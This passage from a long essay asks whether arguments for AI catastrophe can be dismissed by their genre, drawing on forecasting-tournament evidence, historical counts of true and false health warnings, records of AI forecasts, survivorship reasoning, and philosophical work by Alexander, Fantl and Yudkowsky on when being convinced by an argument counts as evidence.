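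The commenter gave a better example from AI itself. Some people had argued that AI had recently reached insect-level intelligence, just as computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. He pointed out that decades earlier, Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had each said AI had already reached insect level. Clever people had evidently been getting the same impression from very different machines, which is a reason to trust it less. These cases are few, but they closely resemble the new one. They bear on one step of the argument and don't settle whether its conclusion is true.

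His most important reply was that forecasters in tournaments also have to choose a class. A coming election or missile test always fits many classes, and there is no rule for choosing among them. Yet forecasters who use base rates still do better, which we would not expect if the choice were hopeless.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

A research agency of the US intelligence services began these tournaments in 2010 to find out how to predict world events. One question from 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two answers. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017.

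The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university forecasting team that competed from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or up to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which covered comparison classes, averaging and common biases. The team measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Trained forecasters had lower error scores in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

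This shows that short training helps, but not that comparison classes were the reason. In the first year, the project taught another group to think through scenarios and question their assumptions, which is much closer to the inside view. That group improved by 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to say which principles they had used. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked were more accurate, but forecasters ticked it for fewer than one in ten of their explanations.

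Karvetski and colleagues doubted these self-reports, since people often misremember how they reached a judgement. They trained a program to estimate from a forecaster's written reasons whether they contained a comparison class, and then checked whether people who scored higher on this were more accurate. They did this for two sets of forecasts:

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
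| Forecasters | 485 paid online workers | 1,948 yearly records of volunteers |
| Forecasts with written reasons | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of accuracy with use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with weighing opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of accuracy with length of the written reasons | 0.12 | Lower than for comparison classes |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The squared correlations show that comparison classes account for about 3% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the 2019 tournament and about 10% in the Good Judgment Project. In the project's fourth year, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the boxes forecasters ticked, so the doubts about self-reports were justified.

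These effects are modest, and they don't show that using comparison classes caused the accuracy. Looking up precedents may be just one of many sensible things good forecasters do. The program's scores were also an imperfect measure, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.52. Still, the relationship appeared in two very different groups of people. Weighing opposing considerations was associated with accuracy about as strongly, which counts against relying on a single comparison class.

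The tournaments support looking for comparison classes when someone forecasts an AI catastrophe, but they give much less reason to trust any particular class. Their questions mostly ran for between a few weeks and about a year, and most were about politics, where precedents are plentiful. Forecasters also learned how they had scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, looked further ahead, using judgements that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, so knowledge of the subject helped even over those periods. But the forecasters could draw on earlier cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons.

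### Using several classes at once

A reader who cannot find one right class of cases can use several and see how much the choice matters. She should first settle on the question, for example whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe this century. She should then list the classes before looking up their rates, so that she isn't tempted to keep only those that give the answer she expected. The list should include at least one class that someone on the other side would choose. Hanson's jumps in growth can't be used here because they give no rate for this question.

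For each class, she writes down the similarities to AI that could affect the outcome, and the most important difference. "Both sound apocalyptic" is a weak similarity unless she can explain why apocalyptic-sounding claims would tend to be wrong. "Both involve something that can outwit people" is directly relevant to the danger, but she has to add that people are designing AI. Classes that overlap heavily should share a weight. If she weights religious prophecies, secular prophecies and moral panics separately, she may count much the same evidence three times.

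Each class's weight is how likely she thinks that class is to be the right guide. She multiplies each rate by its weight and adds the results. The three rates in this example are invented: 0.1% for predicted catastrophes, 1% for general-purpose technologies and 30% for the arrival of a more capable species.

| Weight on predicted catastrophes (0.1%) | Weight on general-purpose technologies (1%) | Weight on a more capable species (30%) | Combined probability |
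|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 12.3% |

Halving the weight on predicted catastrophes and giving the difference to general-purpose technologies hardly changes the answer. Raising the weight on a more capable species from 1% to 10% roughly quadruples it. With the other rates unchanged, setting the rate for predicted catastrophes to zero would lower the third row only from 3.36% to 3.30%. A critic would therefore do better to argue that AI is nothing like a new species, or that 30% is much too high for that class, than to prove that doomsday predictions almost never come true. Someone worried about AI has to defend the same weight and rate, which rest on the class with the fewest cases.

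The result also depends on how the rates are combined. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives less influence to a single high figure. With the weights in the third row, that method gives about 0.4% instead of 3.4%. The simple average is correct if the weights are the probabilities that each class is the correct guide. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which method was used.

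## Counting how often such warnings were right

Replacing an invented rate for predicted catastrophes with a real one requires counting how many warnings came true and how many did not. People who cite past false alarms against AI risk seldom do this, and they often cite just one false alarm. Scott Alexander described an example, which he called the coffeepocalypse, in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had written a social media thread recalling that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and inferring that AI would be safe too.

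### From one false alarm to AI

Alexander thinks the argument from coffee is no better than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He spent most of the essay looking for a more sensible argument behind it. People who use it can't just mean that most technologies turn out well, because they make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They also can't mean that the world never ends, since nobody expected coffee to end it.

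Alexander then realised that he had once admired an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell warns against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible by telling how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander admits that one mistaken denial is no better evidence that superintelligence is possible than one mistaken fear is that AI is safe.

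Both stories prove that confident people can be wrong. This refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain, and few people do. You can remain very confident that you won't win the lottery after hearing about someone who did.

Perhaps the stories are meant to remind listeners of many similar ones. The coffee story may remind some people of the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But others will remember tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which too few people worried about until they had done great harm. Anyone who uses coffee as a reminder would first have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show.

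The coffee example could also be a single case drawn from all past alarms, and then it matters how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener isn't sure whether 90% of past alarms were false or only 30%. An alarm picked at random is three times as likely to be false if the figure is 90%, so finding that it was false is some evidence for 90%. A speaker who went looking for a false alarm would have found one either way, so his example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't favor either figure.

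Even the warning about coffee was not clearly a false alarm. According to the thread, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution. Alexander notes that people did organise in coffee houses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

His own list of neglected dangers needs sorting too, because a disaster that nobody foresaw gives us no warning to count. Leaded petrol does count, because many experts warned about its effects on health in 1925, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). American companies sold it anyway, and the rest of the world followed.

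### Two counts of health warnings

Alexander was too pessimistic about counting, because at least two people had tried it for warnings about health. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University checked 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 against later science. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had described these controversies in 1977. The threat was real in 18 of them (58%). Opinion on many of the cases had changed since 1977, so Lawless could not have chosen them for how they ended.

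Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped readers at the time. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government agent or an advocacy group. They were also more often true if they did not appear at the same time as many other health scares. Warnings hyped by journalists or campaigners were true as often as the rest, so rejecting them would not have left a reader with a higher proportion of true warnings.

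These patterns come from only 31 cases and have important exceptions. For example, Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about DDT, was writing as a journalist when Americans had just been through other scares. The cases are also old, and base rates change, as they have for claimed proofs in mathematics. The sign that worked best is hard to apply to AI. Some of the people warning about it are scientists at recognised institutions, but they are usually giving their judgement about the future rather than reporting a study's result.

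The second count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*. When the agency was preparing the first volume on ignored warnings, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but got none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each one against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, if there were none, against reviews by national agencies or in journals.

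Four cases met the criteria for a false alarm: regulators had acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
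| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The number is low in large part because an alarm counts as false only if regulators acted on it. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but this scare doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That definition makes sense for studying whether regulators overreact, but it leaves out some of the clearest cases of wrong warnings. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise from 4 to 15, or 17% of the list. If the 32 unsettled ones were also false, the share would be 53%.

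Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had been too quick to call risks real. He found that in an earlier version of the study they had treated claimed statistical associations as established causes, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. The published list does have some surprising entries, such as monosodium glutamate, which it counts as a real risk although food regulators generally consider it safe.

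The 88 cases cannot supply a base rate for warnings, whatever the right verdicts are, because a case was listed only if somebody had called it a false alarm. The list therefore omits warnings that everyone now accepts, such as smoking and lung cancer, and scares that faded before anyone wrote about them. The study is more useful as a check on lists of false alarms. Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 risks the study counted as real, the list still contains more than three times as many real risks as false alarms, by the study's definition.

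Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. But they had no count of ignored warnings. The agency's editors and advisers had picked those cases as chapter subjects. One was the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. Investigators traced it to a factory's waste in 1956, but the factory kept releasing the waste until 1968. Cases like this show that ignoring a warning can be terrible, but not how often it is.

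In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists had never seen a new strain of flu appear without a major epidemic following, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to a rare neurological disease.

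Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but think the decision was reasonable given what people knew. As with Hubinger's estimate, a single outcome could not have refuted an adviser who put the chance of an epidemic at 10%. We can only judge such estimates by checking many of them together. If someone issues 20 warnings, gives each a 10% chance of coming true, and two do, the estimates matched the outcomes, even though a critic could list 18 failures.

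### Counts of AI forecasts

The long record of AI forecasts is mostly about when human-level AI will arrive or how fast AI will improve, and little of it concerns harm. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates were often 50 years apart. Just over a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. The forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern, so it looks more like a habit than a response to evidence.

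By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. These failures show that the early forecasters were too confident, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of later dates, because every prediction that comes due before human-level AI arrives has to fail. If human-level AI were going to arrive in 2030, the record in 2029 would consist entirely of failures, and the people who had said 2030 would look no better than anyone else whose date had yet to come.

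Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. The column used to separate experts from non-experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were in both groups. Grace could find the error because the data were public, and Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed it.

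Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% had predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but the difference is what one would expect if optimists are drawn to the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that this selection could make the median forecast about two decades earlier. People are also more likely to publish a forecast if the date is close. So any collection of public AI predictions will contain too many early ones, and therefore too many that failed.

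More recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. From 2021 to 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of how well AI systems would do on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) expected too little progress. It also reports that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

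A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to discuss threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, however, the participants had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters had done so most, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

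The superforecasters had also given lower estimates of catastrophic risk than the specialists. If someone doubts AI risk because they expect slow progress, these results are a good reason to reconsider. They count for less against someone who expects fast progress but thinks people will keep control of the systems. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe themselves for accuracy.

### Memory and prevention

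Most people who say such warnings are always wrong are relying on memory and have not looked at a list of past warnings. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that people remember experts' humiliating mistakes more vividly than the disasters experts helped prevent. This is a guess, but psychologists have long known that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind.

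The effect could be large. If half of 100 warnings are true, and a person remembers 40% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, she remembers 20 false alarms and 5 true warnings, and concludes that 80% of warnings are false. People can also overestimate how often warnings are right, because after a great disaster journalists look for whoever predicted it, while a scare that came to nothing may go unrecorded. Starting from a list made before the outcomes were clear, as Mazur did, avoids much of both problems.

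Warnings may also look false because people acted on them. By 1994, critics were calling damage to the ozone layer a false alarm, when governments had already agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. The nitrites in Hansen and Tickner's table are a less familiar example. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators limited their use in 1978, and manufacturers eventually cut the residue to a fifth of its former level. Two critics later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but any cancers prevented by cutting nitrites are missing from the record.

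The "millennium bug" is harder to classify. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years on repairs, and little went wrong. One Astral Codex Ten commenter recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing and had almost no problems. Another wondered whether those businesses' software suppliers had fixed the bug. These are only recollections, but comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is the right way to investigate, as long as the second group didn't benefit from the first group's work.

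Someone who says that a predicted disaster didn't happen because people prevented it should be able to say what people changed and what was happening before they changed it. Without that evidence, anyone whose prediction failed could make the same excuse, as a prophet might claim that prayer held back a flood. Defenders of the warnings about ozone can provide this evidence because scientists had measured the loss.

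Prevention also means that there are two base rates to choose from. Suppose that 10 warnings all describe real dangers, and that people act in time to prevent 8 of the disasters but not the other 2. The base rate for predicting whether the next warning will end in disaster is 20%, provided that people respond as they did before, but the base rate for deciding whether to respond is 100%, because all 10 dangers were real. A critic can't use the 20% to argue for doing nothing, because that rate holds only if people keep taking precautions.

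### What we can learn from having survived

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of such predictions will contain only failures, however great the danger was. The list therefore seems to be weaker evidence of safety than an equally long list of failed predictions about something else, but researchers disagree about how much weaker.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors who use their own history to estimate the risk of a catastrophe few survive will put it far too low. Their model can be illustrated with 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a certain catastrophe and a 10% chance of surviving it if it happens. The catastrophe misses 500 planets, and 50 of the 500 it hits survive. So only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past, even though each planet had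 a 50% chance of it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias our estimates the way survivorship normally does. One reason to doubt such a bias is that being alive is itself some evidence that the catastrophe is rare. In the story, 450 planets end up with nobody on them, whereas nearly all would still have inhabitants if the catastrophe had been rare.

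The argument depends on whether our survival counts as evidence about past risks. The chance of lasting 200 years is 13% if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and 98% if it is 0.01%, so if survival counts, it favours the lower risk by a ratio of about 7. Our survival seems to be real evidence against high risks in the past, though someone might object that survivors were bound to find that they had survived, so the ratio should be 1. The philosopher John Leslie answered this objection with the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose.

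The survivorship worry may not matter much for AI. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. They concluded that it was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and thought survivorship was unlikely to change this result. But they warned there was no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Even someone who rejects the survivorship worry has to explain why past survival is a guide to a new technology.

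An unbroken record of failed warnings is also weaker statistical evidence than it sounds. If 100 independent predictions each had a 2% chance of coming true, there would be a 13% chance that they would all fail. Even if the predictions were all alike, which they are not, 100 failures would therefore be compatible with a 2% risk for the next one.

We can partly avoid these difficulties by counting disasters that leave witnesses. Alexander says plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. One of his readers knew a sceptic who would answer that nobody predicted any of these far enough in advance. To settle that, someone would need to collect the predictions and their dates.

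### Rules that are right 99.9% of the time

If a proper count found that 999 of every 1,000 warnings in a class were false, it would be reasonable to expect the next one to be false as well. But that rule can't identify the one that is true. Alexander's earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, gives the example of a security guard who stops checking noises at night because they are almost always the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he could be replaced by a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it, which would also miss every robber.

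Another of his stories is set on an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists watch for faint changes in the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm. Their rivals secretly consult a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the people who are always right, so by the time the volcano erupts, only the rock's followers are left to advise her successors.

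A volcanologist might, for example, notice the signs in 90% of years with an eruption and wrongly think she sees them in 5% of years without one.

| | The rock | The volcanologist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with the right answer | 99.9% | 95% |
| False alarms in 1,000 years | 0 | About 50 |
| Chance of a warning before an eruption | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of an eruption after a warning | There are no warnings | 1.8% |
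| Chance of an eruption after an all-clear | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The rock is right more often than the volcanologist, and nearly all of her warnings are false alarms. But an eruption is 18 times as likely as usual after she gives a warning, and about a tenth as likely after she gives an all-clear. The rock's message never changes, so reading it leaves the estimated chance at 1 in 1,000. That message is a fair summary of the base rate, which may be all that some people need. In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi grants that it is easy to see why everybody wants a rock.

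People go wrong when they mistake the rule for a judgement about the case. Someone who is 99.9% sure that there will be no eruption may consult several experts, hear the same answer from each, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were all using the rule that she started with, she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 99.9%. Similarly, ten commentators who dismiss AI risk because doomsday predictions always fail provide no more evidence than one, and neither do ten who accept it because experts' warnings have been ignored before. A reader can check whether a commentator is adding evidence by asking what facts about AI itself would have led him to the opposite conclusion. Mueller's list of past alarms would be the same whether AI was harmless or deadly, and so would a list of warnings that people were wrong to ignore.

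## Judging whether you could tell a sound argument from an unsound one

A low base rate justifies ignoring an argument's content only if reading it would not help you tell whether it is sound. The volcanologist and the rock's followers could agree that eruptions come once in 1,000 years, but the volcanologist could learn more by looking at the lava. Someone who wants to reject AI risk arguments by genre therefore has to consider how well they could judge those arguments by reading them, which depends on the reader as much as on the arguments.

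### When being convinced tells you nothing

In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander described a case where reading did not help him. When he was young, he read pseudohistory such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

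He escaped by reading other cranks. Some wrote almost as well as Velikovsky, and they all seemed to have overwhelming evidence. But one traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a meteor strike. At most one of them could be right, so several theories that had seemed practically proven to him were false. He decided he was gullible about ancient history, and chose to believe the professors of archaeology because he didn't want to spend thirty years studying it himself. If you give him a good argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

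Alexander's condition for this is that false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence, and he should keep the probability he started with. Being easily fooled is not enough to meet this condition. A reader who is convinced by half of unsound arguments and 90% of sound ones still learns something from being convinced, because her ratio is 1.8. The contradictory flood theories showed Alexander only that he was easily fooled. His ratio was close to 1 because the rebuttals convinced him no more firmly than the books they rebutted.

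Even a ratio of 1 does not justify his stated refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Someone who starts out thinking a claim is 2% likely and learns nothing from the argument should still think it is 2% likely. The difference between 2% and zero may matter a great deal when the claim is about human extinction, though it hardly matters when the claim is about the Bronze Age.

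Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks people with little education should be more defensive, because a politician or a crooked businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, which in some circles includes the claim that astrology doesn't work. He is also glad that some people never become helpless in this way, because only they can discover that a belief everybody holds is wrong.

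Most readers know little about AI, so AI risk arguments fit half of Alexander's description. Whether they are also unusually deceptive is harder to say, though the programmer Maciej Cegłowski has applied the idea to them. A reader can partly test her ability to judge these arguments by reading the best case on each side, then each side's reply to the other. If she always agrees with whoever she read last, she has Alexander's problem, but if she can say which premise failed and why, she is probably judging the arguments better than he did.

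Alexander could also defer to historians when he gave up judging the arguments himself, because they broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong. Recognised experts disagree about AI risk, so a reader who stops trusting her own judgement of the arguments has only her starting probability, which depends on a difficult choice of reference class.

### Fantl's defence of ignoring arguments you cannot fault

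The philosopher Jeremy Fantl developed a more careful version of this position in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person if she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and cannot expose a flaw. His main claim is that she can encounter such an argument against something she knows, remain just as confident, and still know it.

Everyone accepts that some arguments can be rejected without finding the flaw. Most people can't explain what is wrong with Zeno's proofs that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. A murderer who hears that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon still knows that he did it, even if he can't explain how they got there. Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects, where clever people on each side write arguments that a layperson cannot fault. The conclusions on at least one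 side are false, so a layperson should expect to meet apparently flawless arguments for false conclusions.

Fantl reasons that an apparently flawless argument is strong evidence for its conclusion only if a misleading argument (his term for one with a false conclusion) would be unlikely to look flawless. Similarly, if a coin lands heads once, that hardly suggests that it is weighted, because a fair coin does the same half the time. A thousand heads in a row are strong evidence of weighting because a fair coin would be extremely unlikely to produce them.

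He puts this in terms of probability. Let M mean that the argument is misleading and F that it looks flawless to the reader. The overall chance that it looks flawless is:

P(F) = P(M) × P(F if M) + P(not M) × P(F if not M)

If misleading arguments look flawless to her as often as the others do, then P(F if M) and P(F if not M) are equal, and P(F) equals both of them. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(M if F) = P(M) × P(F if M) ÷ P(F) = P(M)

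So seeing no flaw does not change the chance that the argument is misleading. This is Alexander's condition again. Fantl adds that a person can keep their knowledge even when the two chances are not quite equal, provided they started with more confidence than knowledge requires.

He thinks the condition often holds when an argument uses evidence or methods that the reader lacks the skill to assess. His own examples include statistical arguments for psychic powers and historical arguments that the Holocaust did not happen. The reader needs to know what such an argument leaves out as well as understand what it says. For instance, someone may defend an honorary degree by listing the recipient's good works. A reader can confirm every item on the list without learning about anything discreditable the recipient has done.

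Oddly, a novice can therefore sometimes keep a belief that an expert would have to give up. An expert who finds no flaw in the argument against it should be worried, because she would probably have noticed a flaw that a novice would probably have missed.

Fantl also considers the "here-we-go-again" induction, which is very close to rejection by genre. If arguments with a certain kind of content have often looked flawless and later proved misleading, perhaps we should discount the next one. He mentions in a footnote that people who fear new technology may be too easily tempted by arguments that it is dangerous. He hopes that a restricted version of this induction can work, but he worries that it proves too much. Opponents of abortion use the same reasoning when they compare the claim that fetuses are not fully human to old defences of slavery. A similar induction would count against science,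 since many scientific arguments that once looked flawless turned out to be wrong. Fantl therefore bases his defence on the reader's lack of skill instead of the argument's subject.

Fantl also requires the reader's own belief to rest on a basis that she can evaluate better than she can evaluate the counterargument. Someone who believes in man-made global warming because climate scientists agree about it may be unable to assess a dissenter's data, but she can keep her belief because she knows how to use expert testimony. Fantl's test is whether a source could give her knowledge by itself.

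A belief that rests on a lack of evidence is not protected in this way. We believe that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has seen one. If we then saw one, we could not dismiss the sighting by saying that we are bad at judging that kind of evidence, because our belief had relied on the same kind.

### Whether a confident denial of AI risk has such a basis

A sceptic who is sure that AI will not cause a catastrophe might read an argument that it could, and be unable to find a flaw in the argument. What would her certainty then be based on?

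She cannot rely on expert agreement, because the experts disagree. If her reason is that she has seen no evidence of such a danger, she is in the position of the person who had never seen a mammal with 37 legs. The record of failed predictions is easier to understand than machine learning, but it supports at most a low starting probability, and only if she has chosen a suitable class of cases and counted them fairly. Fantl's defence would protect a modest claim such as "most warnings of this kind have been false", but it would not give her knowledge that this one is false.

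She might say that the idea is obviously absurd. Fantl thinks that obviousness can be a source of knowledge, partly because it may draw on a lifetime of experience. In a published exchange, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objected that an amateur's sense of the obvious is unreliable because she has not trained it on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl (2024) replied in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong. That is a good answer about cruelty, which everyone has some experience of, but it is much weaker for AI because nobody has spent a lifetime among machines more capable than people.

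Ballantyne also thought that an amateur should ask what an expert would do. If an expert who found no flaw would have to become less confident, it seems strange that the amateur can stay confident merely because she hasn't studied the subject. Fantl answered that the amateur may presume that an expert would find the flaw, as long as she still knows that the conclusion is false. He granted that she may lose this knowledge if she learns that an expert looked and found nothing. Some experts have studied the arguments for AI risk and accepted them, so a sceptic cannot simply presume that any expert would find the flaw.

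Fantl admits that he says little in his book about when people know things. He compares his rule to the rule that you can serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. That rule is true, but a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients may kill somebody while trying to follow it. Since the two sides disagree about whether anyone knows that AI is safe, Fantl's rule cannot settle their dispute.

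People who are sure that AI will destroy humanity also need a basis for their confidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast AI take-off, because the arguments for one had significant gaps and did not yet address many possible arguments for a slower one. When other writers later published such arguments, a number of people found slow take-offs much more plausible, though the essay does not claim that experts now agree on a slow take-off. A reader in 2005 could have checked each step of the case for a fast take-off and found nothing wrong, because the problem was the counterarguments that nobody had discussed.

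### When the source stops mattering

Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to take the opposite view in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 post. He imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears nothing else might reasonably think Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10%. But suppose they then give equally good, full technical cases, and the references check out. If the listener can follow all of it, Barry's fame should hardly count any more.

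Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If all you know is that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler, so once you know about the sprinkler you can forget about the time. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night. In the same way, experts tend to believe true things because there are good arguments for them, so a listener who has fully assessed those arguments learns little more from what the experts believe:

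P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

An argument's genre, like an expert's reputation, is evidence about whether the argument is sound. The fact that most doomsday predictions fail is useful to know before reading one, but it should matter less as the reader checks the premises.

Yudkowsky does not think a technical argument ever completely removes the need to rely on authority. The argument is only "impressive noises" to a listener who cannot follow it. An authority is also more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some steps take decades of experience to judge. In the comments, Robin Hanson objected that people seldom give full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments they publish are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally defer too much. He named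 global warming as an exception, because there is so much evidence that anyone who tries to check it alone will do even worse than someone choosing which authority to trust.

These exceptions show that his view is compatible with Alexander's and Fantl's, since they were writing about readers who cannot assess an argument and he was writing about a listener who can. The table below compares four readers in two genres, one where 10 of every 1,000 arguments are sound and one where 500 are.

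| Sound arguments that convince the reader | Unsound arguments that convince the reader | Likelihood ratio | Convincing arguments that are sound, if 10 in 1,000 are | Convincing arguments that are sound, if 500 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 3% | 75% |
| 90% | 2% | 45 | 31% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The reader in the first row, who is in Alexander's position, relies entirely on genre, while the reader in the last row can ignore it because she is never fooled. Nobody is that good a judge, so genre always matters somewhat, and how much depends on how well the reader can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

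The second row shows the reader from the original example. The reader in the third row is convinced by the same 9 sound arguments but by only about 20 of the 990 unsound ones. An argument that convinces her therefore has a 31% chance of being sound, compared with 3% for the reader in the second row, even though a critic may be right that doomsday arguments are nearly always wrong. An argument that fails to convince her has only about a 1 in 970 chance of being sound, which gives her much better grounds for rejecting it than its genre alone could.

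### Finding out how good a judge you are

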